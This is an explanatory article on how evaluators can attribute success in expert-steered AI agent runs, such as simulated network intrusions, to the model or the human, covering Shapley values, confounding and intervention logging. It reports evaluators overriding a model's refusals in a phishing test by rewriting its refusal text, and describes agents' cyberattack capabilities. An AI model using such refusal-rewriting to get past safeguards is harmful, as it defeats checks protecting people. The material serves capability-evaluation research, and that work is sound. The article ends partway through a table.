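# Attributing Success in Expert-Steered AI Agent Runs to the Model or the Human

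## Expert-steered runs and what credit means

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and software that let it work towards a goal in many steps, issuing a command, receiving the result and then issuing the next command. Developers and outside evaluators test agents on long tasks, and in some of these tests a skilled person watches and may correct, redirect or help the agent before it finishes. If the task then gets done, the result alone does not show how much the model could do and how much the person supplied. This problem is most serious when an evaluator must decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to break into a computer network. An evaluator who credits the model with the expert's work will overestimate the danger, and one who makes the opposite mistake may miss it.

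### Agents, runs and interventions

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave an early description of how such a system works. The surrounding program sends the model a prompt that states the goal and the available kinds of action. The model writes out an action, perhaps after some text reasoning about what to do. The program executes the action on a virtual machine, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and repeats the cycle. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It starts with the first instruction and ends when the agent returns an answer or clearly will not reach one, for instance because it keeps repeating the same step.

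In a January 2026 engineering post, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt, which is its complete record, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Neither the transcript nor the outcome is enough to assign credit. The outcome does not show who did the work, and the transcript records what the expert typed but not what the agent would have done without that input.

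In an expert-steered run, a skilled person may correct, redirect or help the agent before it finishes. An intervention is anything the expert adds or changes that the agent would not otherwise have had. This includes material supplied before the run starts, since a good plan in the first prompt can help as much as a later correction. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in professional software, gives experts two ways to intervene during a run. The expert may watch in real time, take control after seeing a serious error, fix it and hand control back. The agent may also call a tool for requesting help, stating what it needs and why, and the expert then performs the requested action.

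In safety testing, experts have mostly judged models rather than steered them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes them as assessors. Google, for example, asked specialists to judge whether two of its Gemini models answered 50 adversarial questions accurately. Unlike an assessor, an expert who steers a run contributes to the performance being evaluated.

### Why evaluators let experts help

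Intervening in a test can be justified because agents often fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability under test. METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, built its guidelines for capability elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance) around this fact. It calls a failure "spurious" if a small repair would remove it and the same repair would work on practically any task. For example, the agent's software may have cut off part of the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds. A "real" failure has no obvious repair, and METR includes here any failure that can only be fixed with facts or hints specific to the task. In a third class, "tradeoffs", an easy correction for one task may do harm on others. An evaluator may patch a spurious failure and let the run continue from that point, but should leave real failures in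 the final test uncorrected.

A thief who fine-tunes the model, or a large number of users trying many approaches, could easily get past a spurious obstacle, so a test that stopped at that obstacle would understate the risk. METR offered its rules as reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

Kinniment and colleagues mostly gave this modest kind of help in their 48 runs. They repaired faulty tools, simulated the results of actions that would have affected the real world, and overrode refusals. In one run, a phishing exercise aimed at a student who had consented, the agent refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. The overseers replaced text such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task" and let the model continue. These replacements never contained information about the task, so it is hard to count them as a human contribution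 to the solution.

Evaluators also give help to find out how close a model is to success. A model that fails every unaided attempt scores zero whether it fell short by one step or by twenty. In April 2025 OpenAI published tests of two models, o3 and o4-mini, on a simulated network modelled on a small online retailer. It ran 30 trials in each of three conditions, giving the models little more than the goal in the first, hints with a rough plan in the second, and part of the code that solves the exercise in the third. Neither model finished in the first two conditions, even on a measure that requires only one success in twelve tries. The hints helped both models get further through the intermediate stages, up to the point where an intruder first gets the web server to execute commands. With the solver code, both got past that point and finished fairly reliably. Comparing the conditions therefore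 helped OpenAI see where the models got stuck.

This kind of help can change a score a great deal. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), hints written by people raised the average score of GPT-4o, by then an old model, from 0.24 to 0.83 on a set of hard workplace tasks. Repeated rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. The hints dealt with strategy and left the execution to the agent, but the 0.83 still greatly overstates what GPT-4o could do alone.

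### What an inability claim has to establish

An inability claim is a developer's or evaluator's claim that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing. In the simplest form, described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer defines several levels of dangerous capability and argues that the system is safe because it reaches none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the argument to cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways harm could occur, designs proxy tasks based on them, sets the conditions under which the model attempts those tasks, and uses the results to support the inability claim. These conditions should include how much help an expert may give, because if nobody knows how that help affected the results, the results cannot support the claim.

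OpenAI relied on this kind of attribution when it assessed o3 and o4-mini. Both models completed the exercises once they had the solver code, but OpenAI still concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations because neither had managed without it, in effect crediting the code. That seems fair when the help is a large piece of the solution, but much less clearly so when it is one sentence of advice that any competent attacker could have supplied. In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR acknowledges that evaluators overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious, and that misclassified failures can also lead them to underestimate it.

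### An invented run

The run that follows is an invention, and so are all the figures attached to it.

An agent has to break into a simulated company network and read a protected file. Early on, it scans the network and lists eight services it could attack, including a web server and a backup service. It starts with the web server. An expert intervenes four times during the run.

- **I1.** The tool server, the program through which the agent issues its commands, crashes. The expert restarts it.
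- **I2.** The agent is making no progress. The expert tells it to leave the web server and examine the backup service.
- **I3.** The backup service returns an error message, and the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. The expert says that it has misread the message.
- **I4.** The agent stops to ask whether it should continue. The expert writes only "keep going".

The agent then finds a weakness in the backup service, gets in and reads the file. It has issued every command in the attack, while the expert has restarted one program and written three short messages. I1 was a logistical intervention, meaning it contained no information about how to solve the task. I2 was clearly substantive, since it included information about the solution.

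### Three questions about credit

"Who gets the credit?" runs together three questions:

1. Would the agent have succeeded without the expert?
2. Would the expert have succeeded without the agent?
3. How much did each add to the pair?

Suppose that the evaluators repeat the exercise 20 times in each of three ways, always with the same time limit. In these invented results the agent alone succeeds in 2 attempts (10%), experts alone succeed in 6 (30%), and expert and agent together succeed in 16 (80%). Would the agent have succeeded without the expert? Probably not. Would the expert have succeeded without the agent? Again, probably not. Yet each added a great deal: the expert raises the agent's success rate by 70 percentage points, and the agent raises the expert's by 50. (The two gains come to more than 80 because part of the success appears only when the two work together.)

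A more skilled expert, who would have succeeded alone in 15 of 20 attempts, might send the agent the same three messages and produce the same transcript. This expert probably would have succeeded without the agent, and if the pair still succeeds in 16 attempts, the agent has added 5 percentage points instead of 50. If the original expert instead works with an agent that succeeds alone in 14 attempts, and the pair still succeeds in 16, that agent probably did not need the expert, whose help adds 10 points. A reader cannot distinguish these cases from the transcript of the one successful run.

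Counting interventions does not show who deserves credit either. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) studies agents that share a task with a person and choose when to involve that person. An agent may do so often because it hands over the parts the person does better, or because it cannot do the task, and only testing the agent alone can distinguish the two. In that study, the models with near-perfect results alone still turned to the human much more when the human had the shorter route.

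Which question an evaluator should answer depends on the danger. METR's example protocol from March 2024 targets systems that can carry out harmful tasks from end to end without humans being the bottleneck. For that threat, it matters whether the agent succeeds alone. If the danger is a skilled criminal with access to the model, what the model adds to the criminal's existing skills matters more. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno therefore wants evaluators to establish both what the actor already has and which human interventions are still necessary.

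All three questions are about causes, that is, about what would have happened if one party had been absent. Authorship, praise and legal responsibility are separate matters. The agent might in some sense be the author of the attack because it issued the commands, even if it would have failed without I2. The expert may deserve praise for shrewd advice at I2, even if the agent was about to turn to the backup service anyway. If the network had been real, a court might have held the expert liable regardless of the success rates. An evaluator can set these judgements aside because none of them is evidence of what the model can do.

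### The question in practice

In May 2026 several security companies described their experience with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, they consistently found that the models performed best when paired with experienced security researchers, who could check findings, guide the work and tell exploitable weaknesses from noise. One of the companies, Palo Alto Networks, found 75 bugs with the models, compared with the five to ten it usually finds in a month. The false-positive rate was about 30%, but fell as the company trained the model on the environment to be searched.

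The comparison with a usual month is between researchers who had the models and researchers who did not, so it gives a rough indication of what the models add to experts' work. It does not show how many of the 75 bugs the models would have found without guidance. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that a model that performs best with an expert may still perform well without one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported the same month that, in these tests, one model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The institute cautioned that such results do not show how the models would fare against defended company systems. The security firms, by contrast, were working on real software.

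A newer model can also succeed without the guidance an earlier one needed. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Mythos Preview found and exploited an old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system "fully autonomously", meaning that no human took part after the initial request. An outside company had shown that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. A list of the flaws each model exploited would not show this difference.

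Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks raised a different objection, telling Axios that attackers already understand how attacks work and so will not face the same learning curve. If he is right, the finding that a model needs an expert offers little reassurance about attackers who are experts themselves, though it still offers some about novices.

Evaluators can use four designs to go beyond such impressions. They can give the same task to experts working without the agent and compare success rates. They can rerun the task with one or more of the logged interventions withheld, which is called an ablation. They can also restore the state just before an intervention and let the agent continue without it or with something else in its place, which is called counterfactual replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses a similar method to trace the causes of failed runs, but it has so far been validated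 only on synthetic models. Finally, they can measure how much information an intervention carried in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

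## Why a joint success cannot simply be divided

Suppose the evaluators repeat the invented exercise with a new group of experts, somewhat less skilled than the first. Each arm (a set of attempts made under the same condition) again has 20 attempts. The agent alone now succeeds in 2 (10%), the experts alone in 5 (25%), and expert and agent together in 14 (70%). With neither, nobody attacks the network, so the success rate is 0. These figures are also invented, and the arithmetic below treats them as exact, although 20 attempts per arm would leave each rate quite uncertain.

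The success rate cannot be divided by removing each party in turn and measuring the loss. Without the agent, the rate falls from 70% to 25%, a loss of 45 percentage points. Without the expert, it falls to 10%, a loss of 60 points. Crediting each party with the loss its removal causes would assign 105 points for a success rate of 70%. Crediting each party with what it achieves alone would assign only 35 points, 10 to the agent and 25 to the expert, and leave half of the success rate unexplained.

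Both faults come from the joint effect, the part of the success rate that appears only when expert and agent work together. Here it is 70 − 10 − 25 + 0 = 35 points, where 0 is the success rate with neither party. These 35 points disappear if either party leaves, so subtraction counts them once for each party, while the solo rates omit them.

A joint effect can also be negative. If an agent succeeds alone in 70% of attempts, an expert alone in 30%, and the pair in 80%, removing the agent lowers the success rate by 50 points and removing the expert lowers it by 10. The two credits add up to only 60 of the pair's 80 points. The joint effect is −20 points because in many attempts either party could have succeeded without the other.

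The size of the joint effect depends on how often the evaluator would expect two parties to succeed if they did not help each other. The simplest estimate is the sum of their solo rates, but when those rates are high the sum can exceed 100%, as it would for two parties who each succeed in 70% of attempts. The evaluator can instead calculate the chance that at least one would get in if the agent and the expert worked separately on two copies of the network. That chance is 1 − (0.9 × 0.75), or 32.5%, which is 37.5 points below the pair's 70%. The choice of method makes little difference in this example, but it could matter a lot for a strong agent working with a strong expert.

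### Interacting causes and their shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the classic argument against dividing a joint effect in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we cannot find their shares by counting bricks or measuring mortar, because neither man's work makes a wall without the other's. Lewontin was attacking attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. He concluded that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a single outcome each one produced.

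An expert-steered run is like the second wall. In the invented run, the expert's advice to examine the backup service (I2) did not itself break into anything, and the agent's commands made no progress until the expert gave it. No specific share of the 70 points can therefore be credited to the advice, just as no specific share of the wall can be credited to the mixing.

Geneticists had a statistical method, the analysis of variance, that seemed to supply shares anyway. It divides up the variation among many cases, and Lewontin objected that the result depends on which cases are in the population. The four invented rates show how misleading the shares can be. If the four conditions are equally common, the expert's presence accounts for 63% of the variation between them, the agent's for 26% and the joint effect for the remaining 11%. If the expert is instead present in nine attempts out of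 ten, with the agent still present in half, the agent's share rises to 69% and the expert's falls to 26%, even though neither's skill nor any of the four success rates has changed.

In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober separated the question of how much each cause contributed from the question of what difference each cause made. When two forces act on a particle, we can answer both, because each force alone would produce a definite acceleration and the two accelerations add up to the actual one. For a plant's height, we can answer only the second. A seed without soil does not grow to some fraction of the full height, so we cannot credit the seed alone with any part of it, although the choice of seed still affects the height.

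How much this problem matters depends on the size of the joint effect, which the evaluator has to measure. If the pair had succeeded in 38% of attempts instead of 70%, the joint effect would have been 3 points. The agent's share would then lie between 10 and 13 points and the expert's between 25 and 28, and few people would argue over how to divide the 3 points. In the actual example the joint effect is 35 points, so the agent's share could be anything from 10 to 45 points and the expert's anything from 25 to 60, and the evaluator cannot tell from the rates who contributed more.

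Robert Northcott offered a different reply in *Causal Efficacy and the Analysis of Variance* (2006). He agreed that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causes, but argued that there is a better one. If we measure a cause by the difference it makes relative to a stated alternative, then the 45 and the 60 points are both sound measurements, and the only mistake is to expect them to add up to 70. I2 and the agent's commands could both have been indispensable. This seems right for most of an evaluator's purposes, since a threat model usually depends on one of these differences and rarely on a division of the credit.

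Business partners share joint profits, and courts apportion damages among several wrongdoers, by adopting a rule they consider fair. But the fairness of a rule for sharing money is not evidence of what a model can do.

### The Shapley value

The best-known rule of this kind is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Imagine that the parties join the work one at a time. Each party receives the amount by which the result improves when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could have arrived. With two parties there are only two orders:

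| Order of arrival | Expert adds | Agent adds |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, then agent | 25 | 45 |
| Agent, then expert | 60 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 42.5 | 27.5 |

The expert receives 42.5 points and the agent 27.5, which add up to exactly 70. For any number of parties n, let v(S) be the success rate when only the members of group S take part. The share of party i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

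where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i then adds.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies a set of conditions usually stated as four axioms. The shares must add up to the total. Two parties that would add the same amount to every group must receive equal shares. A party that never adds anything must receive nothing. If the results of two exercises are added together, each party's share of the combined result must be the sum of its shares in the two. These properties are attractive to an evaluator because they rule out double counting and because, by the last axiom, averaging the shares over a set of tasks gives the same answer as calculating them from the averaged success rates.

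The Shapley axioms do not establish who produced the joint effect. With two parties, the Shapley value always gives each party its solo rate plus half of the joint effect, here 10 + 17.5 for the agent and 25 + 17.5 for the expert. The 35 points of joint effect vanish if either party leaves, so the parties are interchangeable in these rates, and the axiom of equal treatment requires an equal split. But the rates would be the same whether the expert had supplied one lucky word or an hour of close guidance. Splitting the joint effect equally is a sensible convention, adopted because the rates cannot determine how much each party contributed to it.

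Other conventions fit the same data. If the parties share the 70 points in proportion to their solo rates, the expert receives 50 and the agent 20. If the agent instead gets nine tenths of the joint effect because it issued nearly all the commands, it receives 41.5 points and the expert 28.5, which reverses the ranking. More attempts in the four arms could not show which division is correct.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Neither the expert nor the agent can attack the network without the tool server, the program that crashed at I1. If the evaluator counts the server as a third party, the server receives 29.2 of the 70 points, the expert's share drops to 24.2 and the agent's to 16.7 (the shares add up to 70.1 because of rounding). The agent loses more than a third of its credit because of this accounting decision. Evaluators who treat each step of a run as a party can estimate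 the steps' values by rerunning them, but they still have to make these choices.

The agent's 27.5 is also not a success rate that anyone would observe. It overstates the agent's 10% success rate without human help, and it obscures the rise from 25% to 70% that matters if the attacker is a skilled criminal.

### Experts step in when the agent is in trouble

So far the evaluator has had a success rate for every arm, but many evaluators have only the logs of steered runs. Comparing logged runs that received a lot of help with those that received little can mislead them about whether the help worked, because experts do not give help at random.

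In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the agent has no difficulty in 60, the expert stays silent, and 54 succeed. The agent gets stuck in the other 40. The expert steps in on 30 of these, of which 15 succeed, and leaves 10 alone, of which 1 succeeds. Among the runs where the agent gets stuck, then, 50% succeed with help and 10% without it. Across all 100 runs, however, the success rate is 50% with help and 79% (55 out of 70) without it, so a reader who saw only these totals might conclude that the expert was doing harm.

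The difficulty of a run affects both whether it gets help and whether it succeeds, which statisticians call confounding. Similarly, hospital patients who receive the strongest drugs die more often because they are sicker to begin with. Restricting the comparison to stuck runs removes only part of the problem, because the expert may have chosen the 30 that looked most promising.

The distortion can also make the result look better than it is. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, trained robots to do jobs such as zipping a marker into a soft pouch. In each round of training they collected 100 attempts, and a human operator took over in about half of the failing ones and completed the task. The assisted attempts therefore had a high success rate, but they are evidence of the robot's weakness, because it had been failing in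 every one of them before the operator took over.

How often people intervene depends on their habits as well as on the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, interrupt it in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in about 9%. Yet experienced users let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, versus about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A log with many interruptions may therefore come from a weak agent, or from a confident supervisor who lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong.

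### Each intervention changes what follows

It is also hard to say what a single intervention was worth, because each one changes the run in which later ones take place. In the invented run, the expert corrects the agent's reading of an error message (I3). The agent saw that message only because the expert had sent the agent to the backup service (I2). Without I2 there would have been no I3, so it makes no sense to ask what I3 would have been worth on its own. And if the agent could not have recovered from its misreading without help, I2 was worth little until I3. Part of the expert's contribution is therefore a joint effect of the two messages.

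The expert would also have behaved differently if the evaluators had withheld I2. Watching the same failure, the expert might have given a blunter hint ten minutes later, rather than leaving the agent to struggle with the web server until time ran out. Removing one message therefore causes a different loss from removing the expert, and the losses from single messages need not add up to the 60 points that the expert's presence is worth.

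The agent's later steps raise the same problem. After I3, the agent finds and exploits a weakness in the backup service. This is its own work, but it started from a situation that the expert helped create. Fang and colleagues show something similar in one of their robot attempts. Alongside the robot, they trained an estimator that gives the probability of eventual success from moment to moment. The estimate fell sharply when the robot missed its grip, then climbed steadily while the human was in control. The robot therefore resumed from a much better position than it was in when the human took over.

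### The expert's idea may have come from the agent

Even a perfect log of who typed what doesn't show where an idea came from. At I2, the expert chose the backup service from a list the agent had made. In other runs, the agent may have argued for an approach some time before the expert proposed it.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) describes the usual assumption about such work, that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. In the full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin test that assumption. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistical study of cause and effect) to use Claude Code to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommend whether to extend or end it.

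In Turner (2026), *AI advice and expert judgment*, participants faced four analytical decisions before their final recommendation, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure farms by crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and they could compare farms by adjusting for starting levels or by comparing changes over time. A coin flip, which participants did not know about, determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent was told to make the best honest case for its side, without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence clearly went against it.

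Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some participants had already taken a side before the agent gave its view. They changed 60% of these choices when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

The participants' later explanations matter even more for attribution. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Most recalled their decisions accurately, so they had not simply lost track of events. An evaluator who asked these experts where their ideas came from would have credited them with much that the agent had supplied. However,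 the researchers asked for reasons, not sources, so participants who left out the agent were not necessarily denying its influence.

The experiment also shows an early influence affecting later steps. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a modest direct effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that this p-value comes from a one-tailed test and that the simpler, unadjusted analysis gave 0.037. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. By the time the participants wrote their advice, the agent had already helped to choose the methods that produced their numbers.

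There are good reasons not to apply the 86% to other settings. Herdağdelen and colleagues strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and they studied one task in one profession with one model, Claude Opus 4.8. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Both options were defensible, so participants lost nothing obvious by agreeing with the agent. TecnoAndroid also reasonably objects that following a convincing argument is not the same as surrendering one's judgement. An expert who steers a hacking run and can see that the agent is failing has more reason to resist it.

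We also can't tell from the study whether the agent made the analysts better. Mediafax reports that 3 of the 50 participants with the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without AI. But those 11 had chosen to work without it and were less experienced on average, so this comparison is confounded in the same way as the one between helped and unhelped runs above.

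For attribution, the exact percentage matters less than the demonstration that such borrowing happens and that experts' own accounts can miss it. Older research suggests that this is not unique to AI. An essay in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and their sentences drifted towards the number rolled. The problem arises when evaluators label each idea in a single run as human or machine, and it would be smaller if the expert wrote down an opinion before reading the agent's. Comparing success rates between arms does not depend on anyone's memory in this way.

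### A credit rule from robot learning

Fang and colleagues had to solve a version of this problem to train their robots. A robot's policy, the program that controls it, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt yields a single label, success or failure, and the training method has to determine which movements that label applies to. If a human stepped in after a blunder and the attempt succeeded, labelling every movement a success would reward the blunder. If the attempt failed, labelling every movement a failure would penalise the human's corrections.

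Fang and colleagues apply the label to the whole attempt when the robot worked alone throughout. When a human intervened, they apply it only to what the robot did after the last correction. The robot's earlier movements receive no label, and the human's movements serve as demonstrations to imitate. They argue that the final stretch is the only part of a mixed attempt whose outcome can be attributed to the current policy.

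The robots' success rates on three tasks rose from 36%, 44% and 12% to 60%, 78% and 22% after the first phase of training, and the best later versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the credit rule, because none of the comparisons changes only that rule. The closest one also changes how the method weights the robot's movements.

Counting an agent as successful if it finishes the task after the last human correction would be an unfair measure of its capability, mostly in the agent's favour. Suppose a task has ten stages and an agent has an 80% chance of getting through each one. Alone, it completes all ten in about 11% of attempts. If an expert repairs every mistake as it occurs and hands back control, every run ends in success and the agent scores 100%. The score is inflated because a correction is only the last one if the agent needs no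 more help afterwards. If the agent had made another mistake, the expert would have stepped in again, and only the work after that later correction would have counted.

The rule can also be too harsh. The last intervention in the invented run is I4, where the expert writes only "keep going". Taken literally, the rule would ignore the agent's network scan and everything else it did before that message, even though the message gave no help. An evaluator could skip interventions without content and start counting after I3 instead. But the agent would then receive full credit for attacking a service it had been told to examine, after misunderstanding an error message.

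Fang and colleagues evaluated their robots by testing each version in 50 separate trials, not by applying the rule. For training, a label that is roughly right on part of the data can be good enough, because a later test will show whether the policy has improved. An evaluator who used the rule as the test would have no such check.

The final stretch of a run can show how often the agent finishes from a given corrected position, provided that the evaluator fixes the position in advance and restarts from it many times. This also requires a clear boundary between human and machine control, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on detecting one reliably. That is feasible with a robot, since either the policy or the operator is moving the arms. But a language-model agent keeps the expert's messages in its prompt, so I2 can influence every later command in the run.

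## Recording and classifying what the expert did

To find out how much an expert's message helped, evaluators have to rerun parts of the attempt or ask other people to judge the message. Both methods depend on what the evaluators saved during the attempt.

### What to save at each intervention

The table lists the information evaluators need about each intervention, with example entries for I2, in which the expert sent the agent to the backup service. The entries are invented, like the rest of the run.

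| What to save | Invented entry for I2 |
|---|---|
| State just before the intervention | The agent's full history of prompts, commands and results, with a copy of its machine and of the simulated network |
| Exact words or action | "Leave the web server and examine the backup service." |
| Time | 1 hour 12 minutes after the start |
| Expert's reason | Six attacks on the web server have failed without revealing anything new |
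| What the expert expects otherwise | The agent stays on the web server until time runs out (80% likely) |
| Whether the agent had raised the idea | It listed the backup service among eight but did not propose attacking it |

Software can automatically save the state of the run, the expert's words and the time. The saved state has to include the environment, because the agent has created files and opened connections by the time the expert intervenes. Evaluators must also check that a restored copy behaves like the original. They need the exact words because a summary can hide how much the expert revealed. For example, "redirected the agent" would describe both I2 and a message that only told the agent to try something else.

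The expert's actions also need careful recording. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for computational materials research in which people can only send a message or approve or reject a proposal, and the system logs each of these acts. People may not edit files directly, so an expert can't fix a broken script by hand and leave no record of it.

Only the expert can explain the reason for an intervention. The expert must also write down the last two entries in the table before seeing what happens next. This run can never confirm a forecast of what the agent would have done otherwise, since the agent's next steps already reflect the message. Once a run has succeeded, the expert knows that the backup service was the way in and may easily come to believe that the agent would never have found it. If the run fails, they may instead remember the message as a harmless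 suggestion. Evaluators can test a forecast made beforehand by replaying the run without the message. If experts keep giving an 80% chance that the agent will stay stuck, but it frees itself in half of the replays, they are underrating it.

Evaluators can search the transcript later to see whether the agent had already raised an idea, but a search can't show whether the expert had read the suggestion and taken it up. Memory is a poor guide here. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that most of their analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but few mentioned the agent. The expert should note what the agent had suggested and any opinion they had formed before reading it.

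In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) required their agent to log its motivation for each experiment before submitting it. They kept a less strict record of their own interventions, in a table that gives the time, the type and what changed, but not what they expected the agent to do without the intervention.

Keeping such notes takes time, and an expert who has to justify every message may send fewer. A short form limits both problems, and evaluators should use the same form in all the steered runs they want to compare.

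### Six kinds of intervention

Evaluators can then sort the interventions by what the expert provided.

| Kind | What the expert provides | Invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Logistical repair | A working tool, a restart, a permission or more time | I1 |
| Clarification of rules | What the task allows or requires | None |
| Encouragement | A push to continue or try harder, without saying how | I4 |
| Change of direction | Which approach to drop or take up | I2 |
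| Correction of an error | The fact that something the agent did or believed is wrong | I3 |
| Supplied solution step | Part of the solution itself | None |

Changes of direction, corrections and solution steps are substantive interventions. Clarifications and encouragement usually are not, though they can contain hints. For example, an expert who says the web server is off limits also lets the agent know not to waste time on it.

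I1 is the easiest to classify. I2 is a change of direction that reveals a fair amount, because the expert named the service to examine. "Leave the web server" would also be a change of direction but would reveal much less. Evaluators can capture this difference by measuring the content of each instruction in bits. I3 is a correction, because the expert said that the agent had misread the error message but did not say what the message meant. If the expert had explained the message, I3 would have been closer to a solution step.

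I4 could be classified as either encouragement or permission, because the agent had asked whether to continue. "Keep going" contains no hint about the attack, but the agent might reasonably infer that it is not heading for a dead end, since an expert who saw one coming would probably have mentioned it. When a message fits two kinds, evaluators can record both labels and check whether their conclusion depends on which one they use.

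These labels describe the content of each intervention, which is a poor guide to its effect on the run. Restarting the tool server at I1 gave the agent no new information, but without the restart the run would have ended there.

### Coding without knowing the outcome

The expert who sent a message should not be the only person to classify it. In double coding, at least two other people label each intervention independently. They should know the field well enough to recognise a hint and see the log only up to and including the message, so that the outcome does not influence their judgement.

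Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) report two messages in *Pando* that show why. They set Claude Code to work on a program that predicts another model's decisions from a few examples and measurements of that model's internal workings. After 21 experiments, they told the agent to "try more radical approaches", and it produced the first version to beat the best existing method in their development tests. After 49 experiments, they encouraged "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", and the agent spent four and a half hours on ideas that all made the results worse. The two messages contain almost the same information, but a coder who knew what followed might well classify the first as a change of direction and the second as mere encouragement.

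Coders who agree often have not necessarily judged well, because two people will agree on many labels by chance if most interventions are routine. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of interventions on which the coders agree. pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder assigned labels at random, in that coder's actual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

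In an invented example, two coders sort 50 interventions into substantive and not substantive. They agree that 5 are substantive and 35 are not, and each labels 5 others substantive that the other coder does not. They therefore agree on 80% of the labels. Each coder calls 20% of the interventions substantive, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. This low value is appropriate because the coders agree on only 5 of the 15 interventions that either called substantive.

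*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how closely careful coders can agree. The researchers recorded 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science task, and two of them independently coded all the sessions. Once they had built their list of codes, their agreement on how people worked, such as whether they broke the problem down or pasted in the brief, reached a kappa of 0.84. They also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept, on a five-level scale, which is the judgement closest to attribution. Agreement on this was lower, with a weighted kappa of 0.65, although the two figures measure agreement differently. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-level difference counts four times as much as a one-level difference.

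The coders in that study were not blind to outcomes, because they also coded how each session ended. Even high agreement would not have shown that their codes were correct, since two colleagues can make the same mistake. Estimating kappa also takes many cases. With the four interventions in the invented run, a single disagreement would lower raw agreement from 100% to 75%, so evaluators should pool interventions from many runs.

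Evaluators with long logs may want a language model to suggest labels first. Ma and colleagues had a model score participants' finished work before human graders reviewed it, and the graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores. Most corrections involved a single subtle error that the model sometimes missed. Because the graders saw the model's scores before deciding on their own, they may have accepted other mistakes. People labeling interventions would do better to choose their own labels before seeing the model's.

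### Four published records

Some researchers have classified their own interventions and published the records. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) documented the help they gave, as did the teams behind *Pando*, *MatHarness* and the architecture project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review what it wrote.

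| Record | Length of the work | Interventions | The researchers' own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 25.5 hours | 22 | None directed the agent to a breakthrough |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | About ten weeks | 9 | All strategic, with tactical decisions left to the agent |
| Fei and colleagues | Several weeks | 16 | One-time technical fixes, plus oversight of the run |
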